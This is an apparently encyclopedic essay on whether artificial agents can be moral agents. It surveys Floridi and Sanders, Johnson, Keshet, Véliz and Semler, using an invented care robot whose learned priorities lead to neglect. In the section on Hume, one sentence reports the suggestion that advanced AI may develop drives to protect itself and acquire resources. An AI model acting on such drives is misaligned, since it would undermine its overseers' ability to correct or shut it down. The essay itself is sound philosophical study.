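They begin by defining a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. Each observable is a variable with a specified range of values and a statement of which feature of the system it represents. A car's owner might record where it is and whether its alarm is on, while a mechanic records the state of the engine. Both descriptions can be correct, although one may suit a given purpose better.

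A system is an agent at a given level if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at that level. It is interactive if it and its environment act on each other, so that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state. It is autonomous if it can also change its state without a stimulus. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn.

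Whether a machine is an agent can depend on the level at which it is observed. The computer scientist Donald Michie built a machine from matchboxes that plays noughts and crosses. Each of some 300 boxes stands for a position on the board, and the coloured beads inside stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to decide the move. If the machine loses, the operator removes the beads it played, and if it wins, the operator adds more of the same colours. A single game shows no learning, but someone who watches a whole tournament sees the machine improve, so at that level it is an agent. Someone who can look inside the boxes finds a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, so at that level the machine is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

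From here it is a short step to morality. An agent is a moral agent if it can perform actions that cause moral good or evil. To judge whether it is good or evil, people choose a threshold function *f*, which turns the observables into a single number, and a tolerance *T*. If the observables are x₁ to xₙ, the agent is good as long as

f(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ T

at all times, and it is evil if some action of its own takes the number above T. The tolerance is a human ethical judgement, even when the rest is arithmetic.

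### An invented example

In one invented case, a care home has twenty residents and a robot that visits them. The staff choose a level of abstraction that includes the robot's position, the call bells and the number of minutes since anyone last looked in on each resident. The threshold function counts the residents no one has looked in on for more than thirty minutes. The staff set the tolerance at two.

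The robot is interactive because it answers the bells, and autonomous because it also sets out on rounds when no bell has rung. It is adaptable because, over several weeks, it changes the order of its visits according to where residents have needed it. It is therefore an agent at this level, and because neglect can harm the residents, it is a moral agent.

For the first month the count never goes above two, and the robot is good. But it has learned to favour the residents who ring most often. One afternoon in the fifth week, two quiet residents have already waited more than half an hour when the robot goes to adjust the curtains for a man who has rung four times since lunch. While it is there, a third quiet resident's wait passes thirty minutes. This raises the count to three, which is above the tolerance, so the robot is now evil in the theory's terms.

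The staff could work this out from the records without asking what the robot intended. If they had set the tolerance at three, the robot would have counted as good after the same afternoon. If they looked inside its program and found a fixed rule that raises a room's priority whenever that room's bell rings, the robot would no longer count as adaptable at that lower level. It would then not be an agent at that level, just as Michie's matchboxes are not an agent to someone who has looked inside them.

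### Causing harm and doing wrong

Suppose that on another afternoon the lift breaks down while the robot is taking it upstairs. Three residents wait too long, so the count is three again and the robot gets the same verdict. Nobody would accuse a nurse stuck in a lift of neglecting her patients. The account seems to mistakenly equate causing harm with doing wrong. In the traditional idea Brey describes, moral agents know right from wrong and choose freely on the basis of their moral judgements, but the threshold measures neither that knowledge nor that choice.

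The staff could add the lift to the observables and excuse any delay it causes. But somebody who already knows which delays are wrong would then have to write each excuse into the function. Some wrongs also make no difference to the count. A nurse who delays a visit out of spite may keep a patient waiting just as long as one who delays it to help someone else. To tell the two nurses apart, the staff would have to bring back intention by adding an observable for what each was trying to do.

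Floridi and Sanders answer the objection by separating morality from responsibility. An agent is accountable for the good or evil it causes, but it is responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. Oedipus tried not to kill his father and did so anyway, so he is accountable but not responsible. A rescue dog can likewise be a source of good without understanding what it has done. On this view, it would be ridiculous to blame an artificial agent, and people should repair, isolate or delete it instead.

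The distinction shows that they are not confused, but it makes their conclusion less striking. If nobody can fittingly hold a machine responsible, it is not a moral agent in the sense most of the debate concerns. It is closer to Moor's ethical impact agent with an added ability to learn. The scheme could still help care home staff, who need to notice and correct neglect whatever they believe about the robot's mind, but the old man's family could not use it to determine whether the robot wronged him.

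The method of levels of abstraction can also support the opposing view. Floridi and Sanders's comparison of humans and machines works only at levels where the two look alike, and *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the method to bring out their differences.

### Intentions that depend on designers and users

Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), argues that some levels of abstraction are irrelevant to moral agency, namely those that separate a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it. She starts from a standard account of action with five conditions:

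1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers satisfy all of these requirements except having mental states and an intending to act. She imagines that John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and that each has a gun at hand. John shoots Mary and Jack does not. The difference is that John formed an intending to act, which Johnson attributes to his freedom. She admits this freedom is somewhat mysterious.

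Johnson does grant computers another kind of intentionality. Their designers make them ready to respond to inputs in certain ways, and users use this readiness for their own purposes. Even a landmine has this kind of intentionality. If a child steps on a mine many years after a battle and it explodes, nobody intended to kill that child, but somebody designed the mine to go off under any sufficient weight, and soldiers chose where to put it. Johnson says the same of a program that infects vulnerable computers and teaches itself better methods. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it does, but this shows only that they are taking risks, because the program "learns as it was programmed to learn". She concludes that computer systems are moral entities, which people should evaluate as parts of human action, but can never be moral agents on their own.

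Functionalists about the mind reply that a state counts as a belief or an intention because of its causal role, meaning what produces it, how it interacts with other states and what it leads to. An intention settles a choice between options, lasts until there is reason to reconsider, and guides the search for ways to carry it out. A landmine has no state like this. If a robot does, functionalists will call that state an intention, regardless of who built the robot. Dennett makes a similar point about credit in his remark about Kasparov's teachers.

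AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, supports the functionalists up to a point. Chai and Railton (2025) write in *Agency in Humans and AI* that the program improved as its developers removed human input, and that it found entirely new moves. The developers had chosen the game but not the moves. In a version updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton also say that humans still set most of the final goals of AI agents, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans.

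Johnson's account therefore fits the final goals of most current systems better than it fits their particular decisions. It does not support her claim that computers can never be moral agents. She says nobody can know whether machines' unpredictability is like human freedom in the way that matters. If she is right, nobody can know that it is not. Compatibilists will also ask why an intention should need a mysterious kind of freedom at all.

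### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes a narrower argument about large language models and related systems. He does not require undetermined choices, and he says that his view is compatible with compatibilism. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments and answer for them.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
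3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and cannot regard their actions as their own.

It follows that language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility, which remains with the people and institutions that make and use them.

A state's intentionality is intrinsic if the state means something to the system that has it, and derived if the meaning comes from outside interpreters. Someone who thinks she sees a dog in the yard is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is malfunctioning, not mistaken, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Keshet thinks a language model's output is like the thermometer's reading. In his account, training gives the model statistical relations between pieces of text, and people supply the meaning.

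A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure selects one. Suppose a model that controls a care robot gives "help" a probability of 0.7 and "wait" a probability of 0.3. If it receives the same input many times, it will select "wait" in about three runs out of ten. Only the random draw differs between runs, though an observer might think the model had changed its mind. Keshet concludes that sampling provides variety without authorship. He says the same of reasoning models, which may generate several candidate answers and keep the most frequent one without recognising any of them as better supported.

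Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice, as Bringsjord was when he considered adding a random factor to PERI. But this does not show that language models never choose, because a developer can remove the random draw by making the model always select the most probable token. The remaining question is whether the computation that favoured "help" involved anything like weighing reasons. Keshet says it involved only statistical patterns. Functionalists can answer that even if a neuroscientist described a human decision entirely in terms of firing neurons, the person might still have had reasons. They would ask whether, for example, the information that a man dislikes being touched plays the same role in the computation as a reason plays in a person's thinking.

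Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to the system. This is a good reply to someone who cares only about behaviour, but functionalists also care about internal processes. They can point out that a thermometer does nothing with its reading, whereas a robot might classify a coat on a chair as a resident, roll over to greet it, get a clearer view and correct its map. The robot would have used a representation, found it to be wrong and revised it, so "mistaken" seems a fair description. Keshet might say that the map still means nothing to the robot, but he would then need to explain what more is required. If the answer is some kind of feeling, the argument depends on whether intentional action needs consciousness.

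Some of Keshet's technical claims do not cover every current system. He says that sampling plays no part in training, but developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, which uses outputs sampled from the model. He also relies on the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's argument that symbols cannot gain a meaning of their own if only other symbols define them. Some models also process images or sound, and Keshet responds by citing evidence that text still dominates their output. A robot that sees, touches and moves things has at least some of the contact with the world that symbols need under Harnad's argument, although that contact may have little effect on its words.

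His point about commitment is harder to answer. A model may state that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, and Keshet says that it cannot reconcile the two. Humans are inconsistent too, but when asked to explain themselves, they can stand by one claim and give up the other. Tests could partly show how far a machine can do this, and the results may differ between systems.

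### Four machines

A thermostat does not qualify on either reading. People can say that it wants the room to be at 65 degrees, but its setting and switch explain its behaviour equally well, so they do not need to mention wants. On the demanding reading, its states are about the temperature only because people built it to control the temperature. For Floridi and Sanders, even a hospital thermostat that monitored patients' well-being would not be an agent unless it could also act without a stimulus and revise its own rules.

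A robot vacuum cleaner does slightly better. Chai and Railton describe one that learns a map of the room, checks for dust from time to time and switches itself on or off. They see little reason to deny that it is an agent, though a very limited one. The goal of a clean floor unifies these activities, much as Bennett requires. But that goal is not an intention to do good or harm, so the machine does not meet Sullins's condition as he words it. On the mindless account, the vacuum cleaner could count as a bad moral agent if it ran over a hamster. On the demanding reading, functionalists might grant it a crude goal, but it does not represent the hamster as something it could hurt.

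A chess program seems to have clearer intentions, because its opponents can hardly predict its moves without attributing intentions to it. On the behavioural reading, it intends to win, and functionalists may well say it really does. Johnson would trace this intention to the program's designers and users. Either way, winning at chess is not in itself a moral aim. Dennett imagines a grandmaster who deliberately loses a game to save a life. A program that represents only the chessboard could not form that intention.

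The care robot is the only one of these machines whose behaviour might force people to speak of good or bad intentions, and a single failure to catch a falling man would not be enough. If its arms always lock when it shifts its weight quickly, a design fault explains the failure. But suppose that it steadies every other resident, keeps its distance from this man after he asks it not to touch him, and moves chairs out of his way. The natural explanation is that it meant to respect his request, which is an intention to do good and so satisfies Sullins's condition. Dennett would also look for signs that the robot could reconsider its own priorities, perhaps by concluding after the fall that it had given the request too much weight.

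On the demanding reading, this pattern of behaviour is only evidence of intention. Johnson would ask who designed the robot to put such requests first. Functionalists would examine the robot to see whether a state representing the man's request had stopped its arms. The robot's own explanation would be less useful, because a language model might produce "I was respecting his wishes" whatever had stopped the arms.

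## Moral understanding and whether it needs consciousness

Suppose the old man's daughter asks the care robot whether it was wrong to let him fall. The robot says it was, because he was about to be badly hurt, it could easily have caught him, and he was thinking only of help with his coat when he asked it not to touch him. A good nurse would say much the same. But the robot has no phenomenal consciousness, so it has never felt pain and feels no remorse now.

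Many philosophers would say that the robot does not really understand its own explanation and is therefore not a moral agent. Others think it may understand enough. The dispute is mostly among people who interpret the conditions of moral agency strictly, and they disagree about whether the capacity to grasp moral reasons and act on them involves feeling anything.

### Himma's argument

Himma sets out what he takes to be the standard account of moral agency and adds a claim about consciousness. His argument runs roughly as follows:

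1. A moral agent is accountable for its behaviour under moral standards.
2. Something is accountable only if it can freely choose its acts and knows right from wrong.
3. Both of these capacities presuppose consciousness.

It follows that only conscious beings can be moral agents, so a machine could be one only if machines can be conscious.

Free choice requires at least that a being directly cause its own behaviour. A man injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry does not freely choose what he does next. Formosa and colleagues restate the capacity for free choice as rational deliberation, because people make free decisions by weighing reasons.

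Knowing right from wrong takes four abilities. The agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible". It must grasp basic principles, such as that it is wrong to intentionally harm people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must notice the facts that make a principle relevant, such as that a gun is loaded and pointing at someone's head. It must also apply the principle correctly in clear cases, for example by recognizing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person.

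The third premise is the controversial one. Himma admits that his descriptions of the two capacities do not mention consciousness. He thinks the capacities presuppose it, partly because praise and censure are rational only towards beings that can feel emotions like pride and shame. But this concerns how others should treat an agent after it has acted. A machine that could never feel ashamed might still have all four abilities, unless there is another reason to think that understanding requires feeling.

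### Véliz's moral zombies

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, offers such a reason. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a human being that behaves like one but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines one that gives to charity, protects vulnerable people and sometimes betrays its friends, but feels no joy at saving a life and no guilt at taking one. She argues that it is not a moral agent because it lacks sentience, which she defines as the capacity to experience at least pleasure and pain. She argues that the same is true of algorithms, although they match humans in only some tasks. Sentience in this sense is narrower than phenomenal consciousness, since a being might experience colours without anything ever feeling good or bad to it.

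Véliz first considers whether algorithms are autonomous. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly distinguishes eight meanings of "autonomy", and Véliz thinks most of them are irrelevant to moral agency. Authenticity, for example, is unnecessary, because a woman who distrusts her own convictions and imitates other people is still a moral agent. That leaves self-governance and reasons-responsiveness, which is the ability to recognise reasons and act differently when they differ. Véliz thinks these two matter mainly because moral responsibility depends on them, and she denies that algorithms have either.

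Her main argument has four premises:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that can feel can value anything.
4. Algorithms and moral zombies cannot feel.

Hence neither algorithms nor moral zombies are moral agents.

Véliz imagines a robot that sees a woman struggling with her groceries and offers to carry them. A kind neighbour would help because the woman's arms were strained, but Véliz says the robot would treat the strain only as an instruction, because it has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. Its "values" could only be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. People who consider hurting someone may flinch as they remember what pain is like, and this memory helps guide them. They need not have felt the same pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise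 with a woman in labour as long as she has felt some kind of pain.

This argument leads Véliz to merge two of Moor's kinds of ethical machine. An explicit ethical agent identifies ethical problems and works out what to do, and she claims that nothing could be one without also being a full ethical agent. In her view, a machine without sentience can respond only to proxies for moral reasons. For example, its programmers might forbid it to make people cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer. But making someone cry is sometimes right, as when a doctor vaccinates a child. The programmers can add an exception for vaccinations, but they cannot foresee every case.

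The point about proxies works well against a machine that follows a list of rules, but less well against one that has learned from many cases. It does not apply to a moral zombie, which would vaccinate the child whenever a human would. Several of Véliz's other examples have the same limitation. She says that a killer robot cannot become a pacifist after reflecting on what it does, and that an algorithm that finds poor people for expensive, low-quality colleges never wonders whether to quit. A zombie could do both, or at least behave exactly like someone who did. Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. That was a fair description of most algorithms that selected job candidates in 2021, but it is less clearly true of language models, whose answers often change when a user offers a reason.

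The case against the zombie therefore depends on the third premise. Véliz says that a zombie cannot own its goals, because it cannot feel that it approves of them. If a zombie that has never felt pain stops stepping on a woman's foot when she says that it hurts, Véliz thinks it unclear whether the zombie is responding to the woman's reason at all. This plausibly describes what a zombie lacks, but it does not show that a zombie needs those feelings to respond to reasons.

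### The sociopathic soldier

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a related argument against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, traces their argument to the just war principle that a state going to war needs the right intention as well as a just cause. Purves and his colleagues extend this requirement to soldiers' conduct in battle, and hold that anyone who makes life-and-death decisions must act for the right reasons. They argue that a machine cannot do so, even if it attacks only the people a conscientious soldier would.

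They compare the machine to a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself from invasion. He takes no pleasure in harming people, but he does not treat harm to someone as a reason against an act. He likes following orders, obeys the laws of war and kills scores of enemy soldiers. They say that anyone troubled by his deployment should be equally troubled by the deployment of autonomous weapons.

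The soldier example will trouble many readers, but the soldier is conscious. He presumably feels pain and enjoys his dinner, but he is not disposed to treat harm as a reason. The example supports the view that soldiers should respond to moral reasons, and it counts against machines only if no machine could do that. Semler reports that Purves and his colleagues argue that nobody can program moral deliberation, because nobody can reduce morality to a code. They also suggest that moral judgement may need a "phenomenal quality", and two of them later said outright that robots cannot act for reasons because they are not conscious. Semler replies that if codification is the problem, it comes from how engineers program machines and not from a lack of consciousness, since an unconscious agent would not have to follow codified rules.

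Other critics dispute the conclusion about weapons but not this premise. Dombrovszki objects that the argument also counts against self-driving cars, which may have to make life-and-death decisions too. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) points out that real soldiers do not always act for good reasons, and defends preferring weapons that cannot act for the wrong ones. These may be good replies about which weapons an army should use, but neither shows that a machine could act for a moral reason.

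### A robot with everything except consciousness

Semler imagines that a team of computer scientists recruits philosophers to help build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. She argues that the robot could have each of four capacities that moral agency requires.

She does think a moral agent needs access consciousness, which means that information in one mental state is available to other processes, such as memory and reasoning. A zombie would have this. If it touched a hot stove, it could remember the stove and avoid it, although the burn would not hurt.

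The first capacity is action. Like Johnson, Semler accepts that beliefs, desires and intentions cause intentional acts, but she argues that these states need not involve any feeling. A woman's belief that Switzerland is a country does not feel like anything, but it leads her to pack her passport. Desires are a harder case, because wanting something often does involve a feeling. Semler gives the example of a teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard and probably feels nothing in particular about it. A popular theory defines a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action, and that role does not require a feeling.

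The robot also needs moral concepts. For Semler, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways, including in new combinations. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. Having moral concepts requires at least being able to tell moral rules from conventions, as most people can tell the rule against hitting from the rule against wearing pyjamas to work.

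The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp what "wrong" means without moral emotions. He compares an agent without them to a blind woman who has a device that identifies the frequency of light from whatever she touches. She could work out most of what sighted people know about red things, but she would miss the connections between colours and moods, because those depend on what colours look like. Semler thinks it absurd to conclude that she lacks the concept of red. She could also learn these connections, for instance from red's association with fire and blood. Similarly, a robot that has never felt pain could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave and that it is bad to cause it. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

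The third capacity, responsiveness to moral reasons, has three parts. An agent must notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as reasons for or against acting, and be able to change its decision because of them. Suppose a man can take a short way home that will injure a bystander or a longer one that will injure nobody. He might notice that the short way will injure someone but not treat this as a reason to avoid it. Someone else might know that pain matters morally but be poor at reading faces, and so fail to notice when others are in pain. Semler illustrates the third part with a woman who has to divide money between two people and would divide it differently if she learned that one had stolen from the other.

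Feelings help people with all three parts, but Semler denies that people need them for any of the three. A person can learn that someone is in pain by being told. She can also follow an argument to its conclusion when she feels no pull towards it, or when her feelings pull the other way. Véliz says that an agent can change course for a reason only if it feels the pull of that reason. Semler imagines a woman who has made a series of apparently sensible moral decisions. If we discovered that no feelings had influenced them, Semler argues, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

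Moral understanding is the last capacity. It goes beyond responsiveness, because someone might give every reason its proper weight by following a rulebook without knowing why the weights are right. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account, which lists six abilities. If the care robot understands why it was wrong to let the man fall, it can follow somebody else's explanation and give one in its own words. It can conclude from the explanation that letting him fall was wrong and, given that it was wrong, supply the explanation. It can also do these last two things in similar cases. Semler says that all six are abilities to reason and apply concepts, and that none requires experience.

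Semler can thus accept something close to Himma's first two premises while rejecting his third. She rejects Véliz's claim that a being must feel in order to value things and respond to reasons, and the claim by Purves and his colleagues that an unconscious machine could never treat harm as a reason. Her claim is about what is possible in principle, and she argues in her doctoral thesis that existing AI systems lack mental states and are far from having moral understanding.

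### Whether the robot would care

A robot might have all this knowledge and still not be moved by it. Véliz calls her view Humean, after David Hume, who held that people need passions as well as beliefs to motivate them to act morally. Semler answers that the robot she imagines would have desires, including the desire that other people be well off. It might have fewer selfish desires than humans do, since satisfying them would bring it no pleasure.

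Hume's point that beliefs need help from desires does not settle this disagreement, because it leaves open whether desires have to be felt. The theory Semler relies on, which defines desires by what they do, is itself known as Humean. Véliz would reject it for machines. She responds to the suggestion that advanced AI systems will develop "drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources by saying that this is only a manner of speaking, because human drives work through felt pulls. But an opponent can accept that description of humans and deny that every possible desire works that way.

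Semler also appeals to the widespread rejection of psychological egoism, the view that people act only for their own benefit. If some people do the right thing because it is right, the prospect of a pleasant feeling is not their motive. This supports her view less than she suggests, because a man who helps a stranger without seeking a pleasant feeling may still be acting out of pity.

Another objection is that Semler dilutes the concept of moral agency. She answers that her robot fits her definition because it acts for moral reasons and can be responsible for what it does. Anyone who insists that only conscious intentional actions count would have to explain why, and might also have to deny that people exercise moral agency when they act well without being conscious of it. Semler concedes that her argument will not convince philosophers who put emotions at the centre of responsibility. They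 may even take it as a reason to prefer their own theories.

### A kernel of feeling

The weakest part of Semler's case is the step from people who lack a particular experience to a robot that lacks all experience. A driver brakes without being aware of it, and a man understands that his female colleagues face unfair treatment he has never faced, but these people are conscious the rest of the time. The fact that a football team can play without any one of its players does not mean it can play without all of them. Véliz requires only that a moral agent know what some pleasure and pain are like, and such examples do not show that she is wrong.

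Semler grants that her claim is somewhat speculative, because nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness. She replies by asking what a small "kernel" of experience would contribute. A woman who has been sad does not understand depression just because of that, and a depressed friend could reasonably object if she claimed that she did. Nobody can imagine what it is like for an octopus to suffer, but people understand that it is wrong to make one suffer, and why. In such cases, the understanding does not seem to come from one's own experience.

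Véliz's supporters could answer that people learn something more general from their own pain, namely what it is for anything to be bad for someone. Without that lesson, a robot could state that pain is bad but would not grasp the importance of that fact. This is probably what most people mean when they say that a machine cannot really understand.

But it is hard to say what mistakes a robot would make because it had missed the lesson. If it would misjudge unusual cases, those mistakes are the reason to deny that it understands, and a robot that did not make them would count as understanding. If it would make no mistakes, it can recognise moral reasons and act on them without whatever it lacks. Someone may still think that a moral agent needs what the robot lacks, but would need a different reason, perhaps one about blame or about relationships between people.

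Semler also assumes that an unconscious robot could have beliefs. This is a reasonable starting point because, as she points out, none of the most popular theories of belief seems to require consciousness. But Keshet denies that a language model's states mean anything to the model, and some philosophers think that only a conscious being can have thoughts that are really about anything. If they are right, her robot lacks the first capacity, so it does not matter whether it has the other three.

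### The zombie, the psychopath and the care robot

Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone. It can explain why the act was wrong and offers to compensate the victim, but it does not know what being harmed feels like. Semler sees no reason why this one gap should excuse the zombie. Véliz and Himma think the gap means that the zombie is not a moral agent at all.

The case isolates consciousness because the zombie has every skill that a human wrongdoer has. For the same reason, it is unlikely to change anyone's mind. People who already think feeling is essential will see an elaborate performance, and others will see a wrongdoer making amends. Some philosophers also deny that zombies are possible, because they think anything that works exactly as a human does would be conscious. If they are right, the zombie is a poor test, though a robot that works differently from a human might still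 have Semler's four capacities without being conscious.

The zombie is a problem for Véliz because, if it is not a moral agent, no amount of observation could show which of one's neighbours are. Véliz can reply that other people's bodies are good evidence that they feel. She thinks a machine would probably need a body like ours before its behaviour gave us reason for caution, and that perhaps only biological bodies can support sentience.

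Psychopaths are conscious but show no genuine remorse or guilt and no sympathy for their victims. According to Véliz, they can discuss moral arguments and report what other people think is wrong, but they have no moral convictions of their own. She follows the philosopher Neil Levy in denying that they are full moral agents, and she infers that intelligence does not guarantee moral agency, since many psychopaths are intelligent. She also cites research in which psychopaths with a higher tolerance for pain tended to be more callous. This fits her view that people learn to take others' pain seriously partly by feeling their own.

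The philosopher Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else feels, from affective empathy, the ability to share it. According to the research she uses, psychopaths have considerable cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, while autistic people show the reverse pattern. Aaltola concludes that moral agency depends on affective empathy, which an unconscious robot could not have. Semler suggests that psychopaths may instead understand morality but disregard it, in which case they are still moral agents, though bad ones. Alternatively, their trouble may come from wider deficits in governing themselves by reason.

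Psychopaths are therefore weak evidence for either side, because they differ from other people in too many ways. Even if a lack of feeling explains their conduct, it might not have the same effect in machines. Moral emotions may be how humans normally come to treat harm as a reason, so that a person without them has no substitute. Engineers might be able to give a robot one.

Unlike the sociopathic soldier, the care robot at least states that the harm to the old man was a reason to catch him. Still, a correct explanation after the event would not satisfy Semler. The explanation shows some of the abilities on Hills's list, but not that reasons could have led the robot to move its arms when the man tripped.

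The staff could investigate by running the robot's software in a simulator and changing the facts. If the man had said his request did not cover emergencies, the robot should catch him. If he was bending down to pick up a coin rather than falling, it should leave him alone. Its reasoning should also carry over to cases nobody has discussed with it, such as a woman who has asked it not to wake her and is asleep when the fire alarm goes off. If the robot passes, and its records show that the reasons it gives are the ones that changed its decisions, it seems to have what Semler requires. On the day of the fall, it would have been able to respond to the reason for catching him but failed to, much as a negligent nurse might.

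Véliz would say that the nurse knows what pain is, while the robot has only a description of it. The daughter might well agree, but if the robot can already tell her exactly what it should have done and why, its lack of remorse may matter more to her than any lack of knowledge.

In her thesis, Semler distinguishes deontic moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from responsible moral agents, whom others can appropriately hold responsible. Only responsible moral agents are moral agents in the full sense. Semler does not think that either kind has to be conscious. But someone who shares Himma's view of pride and shame could use her distinction to say that the robot acted wrongly even though it would make no sense to blame it.

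### Moral agents that nobody can wrong

If an unconscious robot could be a moral agent, it might have duties to people who owed it nothing in return. Philosophers usually assume that this cannot happen. On their view, all moral agents are also moral patients, meaning beings to whom duties are owed, but some moral patients are not agents. This is one of five possible relations between the two groups that Semler lists, following Floridi and Sanders. The groups could also be separate, partly overlap or coincide, or the agents could include all of the patients and others besides.

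The usual view is that every moral agent is also a moral patient. One argument for it is that sentience is necessary and sufficient for being a moral patient, and also necessary for being a moral agent. Semler denies that moral agents must be sentient. If moral patients must be, her robot would be an agent but not a patient, as corporations may already be.

Formosa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They have doubts about current AI systems, but they do not rule out a limited form of moral agency without consciousness in future systems that take a hybrid approach to ethical decisions. In machine ethics, this usually means combining built-in principles with learning from cases. Formosa and colleagues also hold that a moral patient has to be conscious, so such a system could be a moral agent even though nobody could wrong it.

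Sullins, by contrast, expects that highly complex robots will one day be moral agents with rights as well as responsibilities. Since his conditions do not require a robot to feel anything, these rights cannot depend on its ability to suffer. If a visitor kicks the care robot, Formosa and colleagues could say that he has wronged the care home, which owns it, and perhaps the residents who saw him do it. If the robot meets Sullins's conditions and has rights, the visitor may have wronged the robot too. Sullins then needs to explain what its rights protect, since behaving responsibly does not show that anything can go well or badly for the robot.

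Kantians hold that persons deserve respect because they can govern themselves by moral reasons. On this view, a robot that can really do the same deserves respect whether or not it can suffer. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen examines whether autonomy could give a being moral standing without consciousness. He also points out that, on some plausible views, only conscious beings can be autonomous. If one of those views is correct, an unconscious robot would lack the autonomy that the Kantian argument requires.

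Another argument that a robot could be a moral patient starts from Semler's own account. She gives her robot desires to explain how it could be motivated. On some theories of well-being, a being is better off when it gets what it wants, even if it feels no satisfaction. A robot that wanted the residents to be safe would then be worse off when one of them fell. Semler mentions a related challenge, that people who accept that some goods do not depend on experience have to explain why only conscious beings can benefit from them. The capacities that made her robot a moral agent might therefore also make it a moral patient. Formosa and colleagues can resist this conclusion only by defending their claim that moral patients have to be conscious. Many philosophers accept that claim, but a theory of moral agency does not establish it.

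If they are right, engineers could build a moral agent that is neither conscious nor a moral patient. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that people should still sometimes prefer to leave a moral decision to a human, even if the human would reason no better. Her reason is that some decisions, especially those that involve relationships or certain forms of responsibility, call for more than moral agency, and it can matter that whoever makes them has feelings and is a moral patient. On her view, a care home might reasonably let such a robot decide which resident to help first in the morning, but still want a nurse to sit down with a dying man's family and decide whether to continue his treatment.

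## Responsibility, blame and punishment

The old man's family will ask who is responsible for his broken hip, but "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them with a story about a sea captain who lost his ship. The encyclopedia article *Responsibility* quotes the end of the story, where the captain always maintained that winter storms were responsible for the loss. One court found him criminally responsible for negligence, another found him legally responsible for the loss of life and property, and Hart adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths of many women and children.

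### Four senses of responsibility

The care robot is causally responsible if its failure to move helped cause the injury. A loose carpet could be causally responsible too, so this doesn't show that the robot is an agent. The robot has role responsibility if preventing falls is its job, whether or not anyone falls. It is answerable if the family can properly demand its reasons for standing still. It is liable if someone may sanction it, for example with blame, a fine or imprisonment.

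A nurse who let the man fall because another resident was choking would have to answer for it, but her answer would probably clear her of liability. Duff (2007), in *Answering for Crime*, builds an account of criminal law on this distinction between answerability and liability. He adds that people are answerable only to those with the standing to call them to account, such as the man's family but perhaps not a curious stranger. Hart's list includes capacity responsibility instead of answerability. This is roughly the ability to understand what one ought to do and to act accordingly, and most disputes about robots' autonomy, intentions and moral understanding are about that ability.

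Sullins's third condition of moral agency is responsibility, by which he means role responsibility. A care robot meets the condition if it fills a social role that carries duties and observers can make sense of its behaviour only by ascribing to it the "belief" that it has a duty to care for its patients. His critics usually use the word to mean answerability and liability. The two sides could therefore agree that the robot might do a nurse's job and act as though it knew what the job required, although nobody can sensibly demand that it justify itself or punish it when it fails.

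However, having a role means rather little without being answerable for it. A smoke alarm has the job of waking people, but if it stays silent, they complain to the landlord. Sullins can reply that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs about duty to an alarm. But a nurse owes her duty to the patient, which means in part that he may complain to her if she neglects it. If nobody could complain to the robot in this way, the tasks the care home has given it are perhaps not duties.

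The roboticist Ronald Arkin objected that Sullins's view needlessly complicates the question of who is responsible for immoral actions. Sullins answered that people will not meet machines they recognise as moral equals for some time. Until then, he would treat robots in police work and war like guard dogs. He thinks the most important moral decision is whether to own and operate one, and that most of the praise or blame for what it does belongs to its owners and operators.

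### Praise for a guide dog

Sullins uses another working dog, the guide dog, to argue that humans do not always deserve all the credit. On the usual model of technology, a user harms a victim with a tool, and people blame the user. Sullins counts dogs as a technology, since people have bred them for human purposes for thousands of years, but he says guide dogs do not fit this model. People praise the dog's actions as well as the trainer's skill and sacrifice.

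He gives two reasons for thinking the dog deserves this. The less controversial is that anything that performs its function well has the same moral value as the actions it makes possible. The other is that a dog has its own wants and well-being, which make it autonomous enough to have a claim to moral rights.

Performing a function well is not enough to earn credit, because a well-made white cane does that too and nobody gives it credit. Having wants does distinguish the dog from the cane, but it gives no reason to credit a robot that has no well-being. Sullins also grants that no present robot is as cognitively robust as a guide dog.

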